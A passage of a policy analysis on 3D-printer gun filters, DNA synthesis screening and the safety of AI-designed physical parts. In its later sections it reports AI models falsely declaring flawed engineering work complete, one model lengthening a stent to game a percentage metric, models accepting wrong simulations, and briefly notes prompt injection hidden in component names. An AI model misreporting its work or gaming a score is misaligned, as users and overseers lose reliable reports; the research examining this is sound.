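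The open-source hardware company Adafruit fears damage to education and innovation, according to the trade site 3D Printing Industry. Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* quotes a critic who points out that nobody makes lathes "phone home before turning metal". But New York's definition includes computer-controlled cutting machines, so a workshop that does no 3D printing could also need a filter.

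Everytown replies that California's law applies to future sales and aims to minimise disruption to legitimate users. Whether it achieves that aim depends heavily on how often filters wrongly block harmless items.

### How often a filter is wrong

Some evidence comes from a related technology, image-to-3D models, which are AI systems that turn a picture into a three-dimensional shape the user can print. Liu, Yang and colleagues tested six of these models in *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (2026), using 1,057 images of items such as knuckledusters, gun parts, devices for stealing card details, and realistic replica guns.

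The models usually kept the features that made an object dangerous. Their average scores for this on the original images ranged from 3.12 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Commercial services flagged only three requests, or 0.28 percent. The researchers also printed some of the highest-scoring shapes, including a knuckleduster that passed a strength test.

A photograph may still not be enough to make a working gun. Liu and colleagues studied shapes visible from outside, and they don't claim that every output would work. The models matter more for objects whose danger lies mainly in their shape, and for designs that nobody has shared. The researchers searched three public design sites for 83 of their objects and found something broadly similar for 86 percent, but a precise match for only 42 percent.

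The researchers then tested ways to stop the models from producing these shapes. Existing image filters caught at most 27.3 percent of the harmful images. A filter they trained themselves did much better, but it wrongly flagged 7.4 percent of the "hard negatives", harmless items easily confused with harmful ones. Combining several safeguards cut harmful output to under 1 percent, with an overall false-positive rate of 11 percent.

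Gun prints are probably rare, so a filter with those error rates would block far more harmless prints than harmful ones. Suppose people print a million objects, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that detects 99 percent of harmful prints but also blocks 11 percent of harmless ones would stop 99 harmful prints and 109,989 harmless ones. About one blocked print in 1,100 would be harmful.

| False-positive rate | Harmful prints blocked | Harmless prints blocked | Harmful share of blocked prints |
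|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 99 | 109,989 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | About 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 99 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | 99 | About 100 | About 1 in 2 |

Filters may block a smaller share of harmless prints in ordinary use than the first row suggests, because the benchmark deliberately included hard cases, while most people print things like toys and plant pots that look nothing like a gun. If only one harmless print in 100 were a hard case, and the filter blocked 11 percent of those and nothing else, it would stop about 1,100 harmless prints in a million. The study's filters checked AI-generated shapes and the images used to generate them, so a printer that compares files with a library could do better or worse.

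Someone would have to review blocked prints to correct mistakes. At five minutes each, reviewing 110,000 would take about 9,200 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. A company that makes DNA to order can hold a suspicious order while its staff investigate, but a home printer has nobody on hand to review a blocked print. Neither state's law explains how an owner could appeal a wrongly blocked print, though the eventual rules might.

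A less ambitious filter could be more useful. Suppose a filter blocks only close matches to known gun files, and so catches half of the harmful prints but wrongly blocks just one harmless print in 10,000. In a million prints, it would stop 50 harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones. Compared with the stronger filter, it would miss 49 more harmful prints but block almost 110,000 fewer harmless ones. New York's law calls for minimum performance standards but doesn't mention false positives, so the working group should recommend a limit on them as well as a detection target.

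## Can dangerous DNA be stopped at the point of synthesis?

Anyone can download the genomes of many dangerous viruses, so governments can't rely on keeping the sequences secret. They can try to control the step that turns a sequence into a molecule. Most people who need synthetic DNA order it from a company, which can check the order for dangerous sequences and the customer for legitimacy before making anything. These checks are called synthesis screening.

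A filter is more promising at the point of DNA synthesis than on a 3D printer in someone's home. Most buyers of synthetic DNA are drug companies, universities and contract laboratories, which a seller can identify. According to *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), a report that argues for mandatory screening, about four companies control a large part of the bulk market.

On the other hand, a single failure to stop dangerous DNA could do far more damage than a printed gun. The risk is limited mainly by the unusual skill needed to turn DNA into a working virus. Hovde and colleagues cite an estimate by Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who criticised the horsepox paper, that about 30,000 people worldwide could assemble a pandemic-capable virus from scratch.

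### From order to delivery

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically. Companies had screening software by the mid-2000s, and the US government published its first voluntary guidance in 2010. The details vary between companies, but screening usually has four parts.

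First, software compares the order with a database of known sequences. It flags the order if the closest match is a sequence of concern, meaning a stretch of DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Otherwise, it can clear the order. *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that databases define most sequences of concern by the organism they come from. This leads to false positives, because even a deadly bacterium has many harmless genes.

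Second, the company checks the customer, because a sequence that is routine for a vaccine laboratory to order can be alarming when the buyer is unknown. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even a small provider should verify the customer's institutional email, affiliation and delivery address. For a riskier order, the company might ask for a licence or call the institution's biosafety officer.

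Third, a specialist reviews whatever the software flagged. They may clear the order, ask the customer what it is for, refuse it or report it to the authorities. The software is fairly cheap, and some is free, but the review requires highly skilled people.

Finally, the company keeps records. If someone misuses the DNA later, investigators can find out who ordered it and what they told the company. US guidance also asks customers to keep records when they pass a sequence of concern to somebody else, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR).

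### What a provider gains by screening

Suppose a provider fills 10,000 orders a year at $100 each. Its software flags 2 percent of them, and a specialist who costs $100 an hour spends half an hour on each flagged order. That comes to $10,000 a year, or $1 an order. If customer checks and record-keeping cost another $1 an order, screening adds $2 to the cost of every order.

A competitor that skips all this could charge $98 and make the same profit. It could also deliver faster and ask fewer questions, which honest customers like too. Zakaria and colleagues call this a classic free-rider problem.

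The $2 may still be well spent. Hovde and colleagues cite a UK analysis that found £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent on mandatory screening, so $2 would buy $7 of benefit. The benefit is much less certain than the cost, because the ratio depends on guesses about how likely a biological disaster is and how much screening reduces the risk. Even if the ratio is right, nearly all of the benefit goes to people who have never bought DNA.

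Liability can't close a gap like this, because no provider could pay for the damage from a pandemic. A company worth $1 billion that contributed to $1 trillion of harm could pay for only a thousandth of it. If all the expected harm came from disasters of that size, screening an order would cost the company $2 and reduce its expected liability by less than a cent.

Reputation is a stronger incentive, at least for large, well-known companies, many of which screen voluntarily. Industry representatives told researchers that even a near miss could be devastating if the public blamed gene synthesis for it. However, much of that damage would fall on companies that had screened properly, so a small, little-known provider still has a reason to leave screening to others.

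Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify, while Hovde and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20 percent of orders go unscreened. Both can be true if the companies that screen handle most of the orders. Some of the other providers may also screen without saying so.

An attacker can choose where to order, so protection depends heavily on the least careful provider. This resembles Varian's weakest-link case, except that here carelessness gains a provider customers. Raising the share of screened orders from 80 to 90 percent may therefore achieve little if the providers filling the other 10 percent are easy to find. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80 percent of providers to screen both orders and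 customers by 2030. They also want policies to make it hard for a bad actor to tell which providers might let an order through.

### A rule on buyers

A government that funds a lot of research can give DNA providers a financial reason to screen orders without regulating the providers. It can require the researchers it funds to buy only from companies that screen.

Suppose the provider in the example makes $10 of profit on each order if it screens and $12 if it doesn't. If a share g of its orders comes from federally funded researchers, refusing to screen means losing those orders and earning $12 on the rest. Let m be the profit on a screened order and s the cost of screening it. Screening everything is then more profitable than screening nothing if

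m > (1 − g)(m + s), or g > s/(m + s)

With these figures, the threshold is 2/12, or one order in six. The table shows the provider's yearly profit under the buyer rule. The last column is for a provider that can screen only its federally funded orders and can identify them at no cost.

| Federally funded share of orders | Screens every order | Screens no orders | Screens only federally funded orders |
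|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $108,000 | $118,000 |
| 20% | $100,000 | $96,000 | $116,000 |
| 50% | $100,000 | $60,000 | $110,000 |

Without the rule, a provider that screened nothing would make $120,000 in every row. Under the rule, a provider that gets half its orders from federally funded researchers would lose half its profit by refusing to screen. The rule doesn't change the incentive for a provider with no such customers.

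The last column shows the rule's weak point. A provider with both federally funded and other customers makes the most profit by screening only the funded orders. In practice, it would have to find out who was paying for each order and run two procedures. If that cost more than $10,000 a year, the provider in the bottom row would do better to screen everyone. Many companies probably will screen everyone, but an attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the rule protects people mainly by leading providers to screen their other customers too.

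### The US policy of November 2026

The United States first tied research funding to screening in 2024, but that framework relied mostly on suppliers declaring that they complied. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced it with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which covers DNA and its chemical relative RNA. The policy came 15 months after the deadline in the executive order that called for it. It phases in over 340 days, until October 2027.

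NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- send orders of 50 or more bases through screening software or a service that the government has verified
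- check who its customers are
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards laboratory, will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and verify the screeners. It will also test screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. The health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions.

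The 50-base threshold is much stricter than the 200-base threshold that *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* reports for the first stage of the 2024 framework. The 2024 framework's threshold had been due to fall to 50 bases in October 2026.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so a university has a strong reason to supervise its laboratories' purchases. Unlike many people who share design files, a university is also easy to find and has money to lose.

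Clear standards might save providers money. Hovde and colleagues interviewed DNA companies and scientists, and nearly all of them said the biggest cost of screening came from uncertainty about how much was enough. Scientists didn't know which orders a company might flag or what paperwork would clear them. Their report suggests giving approved screeners the government's list of institutions registered to work with dangerous pathogens, so those institutions' orders could go through without repeated checks.

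### What the critics say

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, gives three experts' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. All three see some value in screening, but they find different gaps in the rules.

Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he worries that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money to do it. NTI also notes that NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Without that funding, suppliers could be waiting for verified screeners that don't exist.

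Esvelt also welcomes the policy and expects it to make misuse of DNA harder. But he finds some of its wording vague, thinks a determined person could exploit the 50-base limit, and expects a heavy workload for institutions' biosafety staff. His broadest objection is that the policy covers only federally funded researchers. He hopes companies will respond by screening all their customers, which the buyer rule encourages but doesn't guarantee.

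*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) estimates that roughly three-quarters of US life sciences research has federal funding. That should put many general suppliers well above the one-in-six threshold in the example. Federal funding doesn't affect suppliers that serve only private customers, and NTI thinks these suppliers have little reason to bear the cost.

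Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that the policy applies only in the United States, and that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. These would also help against natural outbreaks, so they are worth having even if screening works perfectly.

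She is right about the law in her first point but understates its reach. Foreign companies that want to sell to federally funded American researchers will also have to qualify. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers make around 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and think rules for the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. A rule limited to federally funded buyers would affect fewer orders. Buyers elsewhere could also turn to companies that don't sell to Americans.

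### Congress and other countries

A later administration could revise the policy without Congress's approval. The 2024 framework is a discouraging precedent, because President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, leaving the framework's status in doubt.

Two bipartisan bills in Congress would strengthen screening. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, in January 2026. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, it would require every provider that sells to US customers to conduct screening, with audits and adversarial tests. Members of the House introduced a similar bill on 31 August, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse if they aren't enacted before this Congress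 ends in early January. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two and pass the result early in the next Congress.

The bills have unusual support from industry. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter calling for such a law, whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers. Companies that already screen would benefit from a law that made their competitors do it too. That is a legitimate reason to support one, but Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules can also favour big companies, which find compliance easier. Hovde and colleagues think this risk is small because free screening tools exist and small providers compete mostly on difficult, specialised orders.

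| Place | Measure | Who would have to comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that want their business | Phasing in until October 2027 |
| United States | S. 3741 | All providers selling to US customers | Bill before Congress |
| European Union | Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |
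| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | In use |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Providers, including private ones | Stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms |

The EU's proposal is the strictest of these. National authorities would audit providers according to risk, and penalties could reach 5 percent of a company's annual worldwide revenue. The competitor that charges $98 could no longer legally save $2 by skipping the checks.

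China has no national screening rules, but some of its largest providers, including BGI, have joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen. In January 2026 Hovde and colleagues could find only one Chinese company that had declared compliance with the 2024 US framework. Zakaria and colleagues found little or no screening among the providers that African researchers used, mostly because few African countries have clear rules. They warn that if rich countries set demanding standards as a condition of entry, providers elsewhere may give up on screening. They propose starting with basic checks and strengthening them over time.

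### How well does screening work?

Most screening software looks for similarity to known threats, so it could miss a new kind of dangerous sequence. In 2025 a Microsoft-led team reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that AI could redesign dangerous proteins in ways that existing tools didn't reliably detect. The team worked with the tools' makers on updates that greatly improved detection.

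*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) then gave four updated tools a harder test, run on a computer. Each tool had to recognise about 5,500 sequences of concern, most of them redesigned by AI, from short stretches of DNA. The test also included about 1,000 harmless sequences to count false positives.

Two of the tools performed well down to 50 bases, the threshold in the new US policy. The third missed too many dangerous sequences and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, though other versions of both did better. At 50 bases, the four tools' scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. How safe a provider is therefore depends partly on which tool it uses, which is a good reason to have NIST test them.

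The results are encouraging, but the test used only dangerous sequences that at least three of the four tools had already recognised in full, so it doesn't measure how many the tools would miss altogether. Several of the researchers also work for companies that make screening tools or sell DNA. This gave them access to the tools and a way to get them fixed, but it is another reason for a government laboratory to run tests.

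Wittmann and colleagues caution that if AI becomes able to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones, tools that look for resemblance will stop being useful. In July 2026 they judged that current design models were largely unable to do this. Researchers were developing tools to predict what a sequence does, but none was ready for everyday use.

Good software also doesn't help much if a company is careless about who its customers are. Zakaria and colleagues describe an exercise in which researchers placed orders in the name of a made-up organisation with no laboratory. Of 38 providers, 36 shipped material that should have prompted questions, including 12 of the 13 in the industry consortium. About 5 percent refused the order, while Sentinel Bio's goal is for 90 percent of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030.

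This is the strongest evidence that a company's promise to screen isn't enough. The new policy's tests of suppliers may therefore matter as much as its tests of software, particularly if NIST runs them without warning.

### Watermarks for designed proteins

Screeners also face a growing number of harmless proteins that are in no database because an AI system has just designed them. In September 2026 Google DeepMind announced a way to mark such proteins, which *SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) describes. The method adjusts the choice of amino acids, the units that form a protein's chain, to leave a hidden pattern. A DNA provider with the right key could check for the pattern and whether it matches what the customer said about the design.

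Watermarking a protein changes it, which might stop it from working. DeepMind tested this on proteins designed to stick to particular targets. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them*, reports that marked proteins matched unmarked ones in laboratory tests on three targets. That is a good start, but three targets are a small sample of what proteins do.

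A protein watermark would indicate to a provider that an order is probably fine because it came from a design tool with safeguards against misuse, whereas the pattern on banknotes stops photocopiers from copying them. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes the watermark as a signal of assurance and acknowledges that it doesn't prevent misuse on its own.

A provider could infer very little from a missing watermark, since natural proteins don't have one and neither do proteins from design tools that haven't adopted the system. Someone with bad intentions would use one of those tools. The main benefit of watermarks would be fewer false positives, which could still be valuable when human review is the main expense. In the earlier example, if watermarks let the provider clear half of its flagged orders immediately, the cost of review would fall from $1 an order to 50 cents. A provider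 should still screen marked orders, since the mark shows only where a design came from, and the tool's safeguards might have failed.

### Machines in the laboratory

All of this assumes that people order DNA from a company. A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so its owner doesn't have to send a sequence to anyone. If these machines become common and capable enough, the chokepoint could disappear.

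The 2024 framework asked manufacturers to check the people who bought the machines. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* points out that the framework set no mandatory rules outside federally funded research. Checking the buyer also does little to control what the machine makes after staff change or it is resold.

The November policy addresses this by requiring synthesizers from approved suppliers to run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. They can work offline only in limited circumstances, under conditions that NIST has verified. The EU's proposal would also require benchtop machines to include screening. An older proposal from IFP, a Washington think tank, would require each user to prove their identity to the machine as well, and would penalise anyone who sold a machine without these safeguards.

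This looks a lot like the filter that New York wants in 3D printers and raises similar worries about tampering and privacy, but it should be easier to manage. Laboratories have staff responsible for safety, and when a synthesizer needs an outside screener's approval, a specialist can review doubtful jobs, which isn't possible with a home printer. Federally funded laboratories that buy a machine without the safeguards could also lose their grants.

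Gronvall's objection about older machines is harder to answer. The rule applies to new synthesizers, but many already in laboratories have no such lock. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but doesn't require it. New York and California have also left existing printers alone, but there are millions of those. Synthesizers are specialised equipment whose manufacturers may well know who bought them, so a compulsory buyback is at least conceivable. It would cost less now than after another decade of sales.

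## What changes when AI makes the design?

Now that manufacturing is cheap, design is the main cost of making something new, and AI is lowering that cost too. An AI-designed object is a physical thing whose shape, sequence or specification comes mainly from an AI system. If designing one is cheap, people can get a part designed for one bicycle or one patient instead of settling for a popular design. Fewer people then use each design, so fewer can share the cost of testing it.

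### More designs, fewer copies

Suppose people make a million brackets, and a laboratory charges $50,000 to test each design.

| Number of designs | Copies of each | Cost of testing every design | Cost per bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | $5 million | $5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | $500 million | $500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | $50 billion | $50,000 |

If an untested bracket causes $10 of expected harm, as in the earlier example, testing is worth its cost only in the first row. In the other two rows, it is better for society to leave every bracket untested and accept $10 million of expected harm, which is $5 million more than testing 100 designs would have cost. Custom brackets are still worth having if the better fit is worth more than $5 to the average buyer.

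A one-off design also has no record of past failures. If every bracket is different, other owners learn very little when one breaks, unless their designs share the same flaw.

Many custom objects will fall between these extremes, because they will be resized versions of one adjustable design. If 10,000 people order handlebar grips fitted to their hands from one template, a $50,000 test of the template again costs $5 per person. This works only if changing a dimension has predictable effects. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) describes an AI-written design in which the setting for a flange's radius also moved the bolt holes and the base of a cone. At the smallest setting, the stress was three times that in the correct design. A laboratory would therefore need to test a template at several sizes.

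### How cheap design has become

Engineers often check a part with finite element analysis, which divides a digital model into thousands of small pieces and calculates how a load stretches, squeezes or bends each one. The result shows where the part is likely to fail, so the engineer can change the design before anyone makes the part. AI agents, which are systems that use software tools over many steps, can now do much of this work.

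In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent to improve. A stent is a small tube of metal struts that holds a blood vessel open, and it is most likely to crack where the struts bend as it expands. The AI could adjust about 1,650 values in the design and simulate 14 new versions. Its best version reduced the strain in the bends, which is how much the metal there deforms, by 32 percent. An industrial optimisation program allowed the same number of simulations reduced it by 10 percent. The AI calls cost $19, not counting computing time, and the simulations took 35 hours.

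However, a person had already written the simulation and the code that let the AI adjust the stent's features. Every new type of part needs this preparation, so design still has a fixed cost.

Physical work may now take longer than design. MIT News' *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026) describes a competition that gave undergraduates four weeks to design, build and test a small jet engine with help from AI. One team fired its engine successfully. Zoltan Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, said manufacturing was still the slowest step and engineering judgment made the biggest difference.

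Hobbyists are using these tools too. The blog post *Artificial Intelligence doing CAD* (tsp, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex designed a planetary gearbox in about an hour, with some human steering. The printed gearbox worked the first time. The blogger also printed a lawnmower cutting disk that ChatGPT had designed, but the post doesn't describe any test of it. A spinning disk can badly injure someone if it breaks, but nobody will spend $50,000 testing a disk for a single mower.

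### How often the designs work

AI models can now produce a shape easily, but meeting an engineer's requirements is much harder. In a test with 97 simple parts, such as plates with holes and L-shaped brackets, the four best models produced a complete shape about 99 percent of the time. Singh and colleagues asked eight older models to write programs for 300 parts each. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 ran and made a valid solid, but 58 percent of those solids failed to meet at least one stated requirement.

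*Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) set a tougher test with 50 engineering briefs. One was for an off-road vehicle frame that could survive a rollover. None of 400 first attempts by OpenAI and Anthropic models met every requirement. GPT-5.5 then revised each design using the results of finite element analysis. After up to ten attempts, 9 of the 50 designs passed.

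Some of those repairs were real engineering, such as replacing an overly slender steel column with a braced box. In three of the nine cases, the physics had mostly been right, and the AI only had to supply labels or weights that the checking software needed. Another repair corrected a spacecraft panel that weighed about 70 kilograms per square metre, when a passing version weighed 4.2. The two panels looked much the same from outside, so someone judging by a picture would probably have missed the error.

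Newer AI models can design some working mechanisms. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Actually Work?*, tested four of them on 46 tasks, including clamps, alarm clocks and coin sorters. Between them, the models solved 34 in simulation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did best overall, but solved only 5 of the 15 most complex tasks. All four models did worst on tasks that depended on how parts touch, slide, lock and release.

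Good feedback made a large difference. GPT-6 Astra solved 22 tasks when a second AI agent prepared physical tests suited to each mechanism, compared with 8 in a simpler set-up.

The strongest models often declare flawed work complete, which is more worrying than how often they fail. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 306 tasks in professional engineering software. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7 out of 100. It declared flawed work complete in 74 percent of its failures, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 87 percent of its own. In one run, the model gave a mounting hole the wrong role and then reported that it had met every requirement. Several weaker models mostly ran out of time, which at least shows the user that something went wrong. A home user who receives a finished file and a confident report has little reason to look for a mistake.

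### Four printed rockets

Most of these results come from simulations, but in *RocketSmith*, Pak, Barkley and colleagues (2026) built and launched rockets that their AI system had designed. The system worked out each rocket's dimensions, simulated its flight and produced files for the printed parts. It also calculated whether the centre of gravity was far enough ahead of the point where air pressure acts to keep the rocket from tumbling. The system then adjusted the design using better estimates of the parts' weights from printing software.

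The researchers printed four rockets, inspected them by hand and launched them. All four flew stably, and two came back fit to fly again. Altimeter data from some flights showed the rockets reached about 80 percent of the predicted height.

Pak and colleagues regard this as good agreement between simulation and experiment. It is good enough for a hobby rocket, whose owner loses little if it flies lower than expected. A similar error in the strength of a handlebar clamp would be more serious, since a clamp that should hold 100 kilograms might break at 80. The flights are also weak evidence of what happens without expert users, because people who knew rocketry checked the rockets before launch.

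### Can simulation replace the laboratory?

Suppose an AI-run simulation costs $20 and cuts the expected harm per copy from $10 to $5. It then breaks even at four copies, while the laboratory test breaks even at 5,000. If the simulation cost less than $5, it would be worth running even for a single copy.

Free riding is also less of a problem with one-off designs. Someone who checks a clamp for their own bicycle gets most of the benefit, and nobody else is waiting to use the result. This gives the owner a good reason to spend $5 on the check, though it doesn't protect a pedestrian whom the cyclist might hit. Many hobby designs get no engineering analysis, so even a mediocre simulation could make them safer.

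A simulation tests the design file, but people use the printed part, which may be much weaker. A simulation of the Cozy aircraft's elbow would have been wrong if the engineer had trusted the vendor's figure for the plastic. It might also have left out the airbrake's effect, because nobody had thought of it.

The stent shows both the value and the limits of a fast simulation. To save time, the researchers left out crimping, the step that squeezes a stent onto a balloon before a doctor inserts it. They later tested one of the AI's earlier designs in a much slower simulation that included crimping and damage to the metal. The fast simulation had shown a 25 percent reduction in strain, and the fuller one showed 14 percent. Damage at the worst spot fell by 63 percent. However, the new stent needed about 16 percent more force to crimp, some of its tips touched, and slightly more of the metal reached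 the point where failure begins. The AI had found a real improvement, but the simulation it used couldn't reveal the problems with crimping.

A simulation can also finish without errors and still give a bad answer. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, the analysis software failed in 5 of 1,809 attempts. In another 554, it produced a result, but the part broke an engineering limit or behaved differently from the reference design.

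An AI that tries to improve a score may also do so without improving the object. Stents get shorter as they expand, and doctors want this shortening to be small. In early trials, GPT-6 Astra twice proposed a longer stent, which reduced the shortening as a percentage without any real benefit. Starostina and colleagues prevented this by setting the limit in millimetres.

### When the same model designs and checks

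A checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the designer. Suppose one AI design in 100 has a dangerous flaw. If an independent checker misses 10 percent of these flaws, one design in 1,000 gets through with a dangerous flaw. If the checker tends to miss the same flaws as the designer, and so misses 80 percent of them, eight in 1,000 do.

When Starostina and colleagues had six AI models write their own simulations of a simple bar, the weakest of the models accepted simulations that measured the wrong thing, and then reported success. For the stent, the researchers therefore did not let the AI control the simulation or the scoring.

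The blogger tsp describes a similar problem with coordinates. The AI would mix up two frames of reference and produce formulas that agreed with one another but put a feature in the wrong place. Checking the formulas with more mathematics didn't reliably reveal the error, but a picture of the part often did, for instance by showing that a hole stopped before it reached the far side. However, Gao and colleagues point out that a rendered view can't confirm an exact depth or angle. Software that measures the part can catch errors in either.

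Using another company's model as the checker should help, but perhaps less than people expect. All seven models that Gao and colleagues tested scored zero on the same 129 tasks. Their average scores suggest that, if their failures had been unrelated, all seven would have scored zero on only about 26. Much of the overlap must come from tasks that are hard for any model, and two models can fail the same task for different reasons. Still, a second model is least likely to help on the tasks that the first one fails.

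### One mistake in many designs

If most people use the same few AI models to design products, one model could repeat a mistake across products that seem unrelated. It might consistently underestimate how much a plastic weakens in the sun, and so make bicycle clamps, shelf brackets and toy parts all slightly too thin. Human engineers make mistakes too, but thousands of engineers make different ones. In *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025) warn that biases from AI design systems may be more dangerous than those of human teams because they are "global and systematic".

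Suppose people make a million AI-designed objects, and each has a separate one-in-10,000 chance of injuring someone. About 100 people would be hurt. Now suppose instead that the objects are safe unless the model's designs share a flaw, which has a 1 percent chance of existing and would injure 10,000 people. The expected number of injuries is still 100, but if the flaw exists, 100 times as many people are hurt. At $100,000 per injury, damages would be $1 billion instead of $10 million. A company that could easily pay for ordinary accidents might be judgment-proof against a shared flaw. Its insurer would also have trouble paying, because insurers rely on most customers not having losses at the same time.

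One advantage of a shared flaw is that a single discovery can help everyone, because the developer can then correct the model and warn people who used the faulty version. But investigators may not connect a broken clamp with a broken shelf unless they know that the same model designed both.

### Principles for AI-driven design

Göpfert and colleagues mainly consider a future in which AI designs products with little human involvement. They expect people to check designs less carefully as errors become rarer, so each remaining error is more likely to get through. The false reports of completed work in Gao and colleagues' tests add to that concern, because a user would have to find the error without warning.

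Some other risks don't involve a technical error. An AI might overlook a requirement that seems too obvious to mention. For example, it might design a rain jacket with a coating that repels water well but is toxic, which a human engineer would reject to protect people's health and the environment. An attacker could hide instructions to the AI in a component's name or in an engraving on a digital part. Lower design costs could also help people develop harmful products, and a company that replaces its engineers with AI loses people who might have objected.

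The authors propose five groups of principles:

- People should control the overall process and be accountable for it.
- The responsible people should understand a design well enough to judge its safety, and should also test it.
- The task should have narrow limits, and the AI should have access only to what it needs.
- The AI should ask when an instruction is unclear, and people should judge the design in its wider setting.
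- Engineers should keep revising these practices as the technology changes.

Under the strictest rule, which is in the third group, a system that generates designs must not check its own work or change the requirements, because it could make a bad design pass by changing the test. The stent researchers followed a similar rule by fixing the objective and limits before the AI began.

These principles suit a company with engineers and a budget for testing. They are harder to apply to someone who types a request at home, can't judge the result and wants only one copy. The paper also acknowledges that its argument is theoretical and needs evidence.

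### Who is the designer in law?

Göpfert and colleagues worry that responsibility will be spread so widely that people blame the computer. Suppose the neighbour from the earlier example asks an AI to design a handlebar clamp, has a print shop make it and sells it to the rider. The clamp breaks because the AI designed one of its walls too thin. The rider can't sue the AI, so she has to consider suing the neighbour, the shop or the AI company.

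In the United States, the neighbour's position is much the same as before. If the rider has to prove negligence, she could argue that he was careless to sell a safety-critical part without asking anyone qualified to check it. The shop is clearly a business, but American courts often excuse a manufacturer that followed a customer's design unless the danger was obvious, and a wall one millimetre too thin probably isn't an obvious danger.

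The AI company has the most money but several defences. It can argue that it supplied a general-purpose tool, that it told users to check the results, and that the neighbour chose to sell the clamp. The Florida chatbot ruling would help the rider, but it concerned a very different kind of harm.

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in different ways. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when a professional, such as an engineer, uses their AI to serve a client, but only if the developer publishes certain information about the system. The engineer would remain responsible for the work. That makes some sense if the engineer can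 spot a bad design, but the neighbour isn't trained to do that. Like the DNA screening bills, both will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass them.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence claims easier. It would have given injured people access to evidence and let courts presume a link between a person's fault and what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so negligence claims over AI designs still depend on each EU country's own law.

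The EU's new product liability directive fills part of this gap by counting software, including AI systems, as a product. It also treats someone who has a product designed or manufactured for them as a manufacturer, so if the neighbour sells clamps commercially, he can't escape strict liability by saying that an AI designed them. The shop that made the clamp also counts as a manufacturer.

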